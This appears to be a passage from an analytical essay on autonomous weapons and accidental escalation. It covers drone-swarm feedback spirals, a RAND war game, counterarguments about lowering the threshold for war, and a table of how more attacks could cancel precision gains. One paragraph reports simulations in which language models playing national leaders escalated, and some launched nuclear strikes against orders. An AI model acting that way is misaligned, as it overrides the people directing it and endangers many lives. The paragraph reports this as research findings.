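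### Machines that react to machines

Altmann and Sauer worry most about a crisis in which two rivals keep swarms of autonomous drones close together. Each side fears losing its swarm to a surprise attack, so it programs the drones to respond within a split second. One swarm's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and fires. The other side's software then detects a real attack and fires back.

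Whether the exchange stops or grows depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose side A launches *a* attacks for every attack it detects, and side B launches *b*. Each full round of responses multiplies the number of attacks by *a* × *b*. If *a* and *b* are both one half, the exchange soon dies out. If both are two and each response takes five seconds, one mistaken shot leads to 4,096 attacks in the twelfth response, a minute later. A commander who needed two minutes to find out what had happened would be too late to prevent this. Real swarms would run out of drones, and the responses would be this fast only at short range, but the software could still start a battle that no commander wanted.

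Altmann and Sauer show that software can already interact in this way. In 2011, two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until a biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million, though nobody bought it. On 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse on the New York stock market, until automatic safeguards paused trading. No authority can halt a battle between two states the way an exchange can halt trading.

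In the Cold War, people repeatedly stopped false alarms from becoming wars. Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for a nuclear attack, and American computers made the same mistake with a training tape. Officers had time to check, because ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive. Altmann and Sauer fear that drones fighting at machine speed would leave people no time to check.

The danger of an escalating spiral is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly analogy. The pricing programs had no instructions to avoid a spiral, whereas an army could order its swarm to evade an attack, or to return fire only up to a fixed limit. Altmann and Sauer would reply that a swarm with such orders might lose to one without them, which is the usual military argument for speed. They also accept that a spiral requires autonomous weapons on both sides, so it would not arise when a rich country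 attacks a poor one. The war in Ukraine can't settle the matter because both armies were already fighting at full scale before they had such drones.

### RAND's war game

RAND, an American research organisation, tried out the problem in a war game that it published in 2020. China faced the United States, Japan and South Korea, and every side had autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, describes how the crisis developed:

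1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that supported its commanders, with little effect.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fire without human approval. China only watched.
3. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
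4. China then tried to keep civilian ships from leaving Japan, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt Chinese submarines, and China shot down the uncrewed ones.
5. Japan and the United States decided that this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets and caused casualties. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

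RAND reported that the speed of the autonomous systems in its wargame had led to inadvertent escalation, in which a side's deliberate action provokes the other more than it meant to. Yuna Wong, who worked on the game, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. She had wondered whether robots might destroy each other while nobody cared, but the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

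These events support the general worry better than the particular fear about speed. The missile defences that could fire by themselves provoked nothing. A machine's plan confused the players, and China attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft because nobody would die. People then chose to sink the submarine. This fits Lin-Greenberg's view that machines absorb the early attacks, but it also suggests that those attacks can lead to one that kills somebody. RAND described only one game, with no comparison game without autonomous systems, so human commanders might have done just as badly.

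According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND judged from its game that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines fought at the front, as Japan and the United States mostly arranged it. Escalation was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were at the front, which was closer to China's arrangement. Piloted drones fit the safer arrangement. A state that defends itself with soldiers and crewed ships against an autonomous attack is in a much worse position, even if it does nothing rash itself. But the safer arrangement put Japan and the United States at a military disadvantage, because they left the initiative to China.

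Experiments with language models are relevant when machines help make the decisions. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a simulation by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five models played national leaders. All five escalated early, some of them suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Xu and colleagues (2025) had similar results with twelve newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against orders. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the experiments tested AI as a commander, not as the software in a drone. These results are a reason to be careful about software that recommends targets or plans campaigns, which most proposed bans on autonomous weapons would not cover.

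CNAS (2021) adds that wars fought faster than people can follow would also be harder to end. Two governments can agree on a ceasefire only if they can make their forces stop, and an autonomous drone that has lost its radio link may keep attacking after both sides have agreed.

Altmann and Sauer consider a treaty aimed only at these dangers, in which the leading military powers could limit encounters between swarms and forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer doubt that states would accept the loss of military capability, and they prefer a general ban. Yet the most powerful states would gain most from avoiding an accidental war with each other, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline during the Cold War for a similar reason.

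### The replies

Defenders of autonomous weapons often answer that the same argument would also rule out body armour and long-range missiles, which make war easier to accept by protecting soldiers. This reply works against anyone who would ban a weapon solely because it lowers the threshold for war. Few people would want a government to leave its soldiers exposed so that the fear of losing them kept it peaceful.

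The reply doesn't show that the threshold stays the same, though, and the size of the effect matters. Body armour saves some soldiers, but all of them are still in danger in battle. Long-range missiles are a closer comparison, and they probably did make force easier to use. The United States fired cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and at a Syrian airfield in 2017. It is hard to believe either president would have sent troops instead. Both attacks were over within a day, and the price of the missiles, about a million dollars or more each, discouraged a long campaign. Cheap autonomous weapons would remove most of that financial limit as well as the risk to soldiers.

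Another reply is that strong defences deter attacks. A small country with too few soldiers could use autonomous drones to inflict heavy losses on an invader, and the prospect of those losses might prevent an invasion. This is a good argument if the weapons help defenders more than attackers. The war in Ukraine supports it, because drones have made it hard for either army to advance. Altmann and Sauer, however, think swarms will favour the attacker, because they can strike from many directions at once and overwhelm the defences. They expect the combination of low cost, less risk to soldiers and the ability to swarm to give a strong incentive to attack first. Both views could be right about different weapons. A short-range drone that waits for tanks near a border does not threaten another country's capital, but a swarm that can reach airfields or nuclear submarines might tempt its owner to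 strike in a crisis, or frighten the other side into striking.

RAND's game complicates the deterrence argument too. It suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an enemy knows that killing soldiers will anger their government. But it also suggested that allies might not see replacing soldiers with machines as a weaker commitment. A single game cannot show which effect is larger.

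Easier intervention can also be good. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States became very reluctant to send troops to Africa, and it did little to stop the genocide in Rwanda the following year. A government that could have sent machines might have acted. Walsh and Schulzke mention this possible benefit, and the journalist Zack Beauchamp and the philosopher Julian Savulescu had argued that drones would make humanitarian interventions more likely. The survey doesn't support their argument, because stopping mass killings was the one goal for which participants preferred piloted aircraft to drones. Walsh and Schulzke could not explain why.

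The larger difficulty is that a lower threshold for war applies to unjust causes as well as just ones. Governments that start unjust wars usually say, and may believe, that they are in the right. Easier intervention is a net benefit only if the additional just wars do more good than the additional unjust wars do harm, and nobody has shown that. Stopping a genocide is also hard for an autonomous weapon, because the killers and their victims may be neighbours who dress alike.

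### How many more attacks would cancel the gain

If autonomous weapons reduce civilian deaths per attack by a fraction *r*, total civilian deaths stay the same when the number of attacks rises to 1/(1 − *r*) times what it was. If *r* is 40 percent, a rise in attacks of about 67 percent cancels the gain (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67).

| Fall in civilian deaths per attack | Rise in attacks that cancels it |
|---|---|
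| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 150% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 90% | 900% |

The increases in wars and in attacks per war multiply, so even fairly small ones could together cancel the benefit of a more precise weapon. If wars became 20 percent more frequent and each involved 40 percent more attacks, total attacks would rise by 68 percent, just enough to cancel a 40 percent cut in civilian deaths per attack. A weapon that cut deaths per attack by 90 percent would still save civilians unless attacks became ten times as common.

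Nobody knows the real value of *r* for autonomous weapons, and the 20 percent fall in civilian harm in Afghanistan came from new tactics. Civilian harm is uncertain even in well-studied campaigns. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which tracked American drone strikes in Pakistan, estimated that civilians were between 11 and 39 percent of the dead. The highest estimate is more than three times the lowest, so a 40 percent improvement could easily be too small to detect.

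Evidence about the number of attacks is no better. The survey experiments measure approval, and no one can convert a small change on a four-point scale into a number of wars. U.S. drone strikes in Pakistan rose about thirtyfold between 2007 and 2010, and a weapon would have to cut deaths per attack by about 97 percent to offset such an increase. But much of the rise came from looser rules, and some strikes may have replaced Pakistani army operations that would have killed more civilians. Anyone who predicts whether autonomous weapons will save lives overall is therefore guessing at two unmeasured quantities, the number of attacks and the deaths per attack.

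The calculation also leaves out indirect deaths from hunger, disease and the collapse of hospitals. A more accurate weapon prevents few of these deaths if it also helps to start the war. Escalation between machines is harder to include because it might be very unlikely but very destructive. If it added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a war that killed a million people, it would add 1,000 expected deaths, more than the 580 civilian deaths from short-range drones that the UN recorded in Ukraine in 2025. The one-in-a-thousand chance is hypothetical, and war games cannot establish the true probability.

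The number of attacks may also rise because each attack kills fewer people. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people thought the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones, so a safer weapon would probably be more popular. Military rules could have a similar effect. For example, an army might forbid attacks on a certain kind of target if it expects more than three civilian deaths. Its planners would reject an attack expected to kill five civilians, but would approve it if a new weapon reduced the expected deaths by 40 percent, to three. Even if the weapon worked as designed, three civilians would die who would otherwise have lived.
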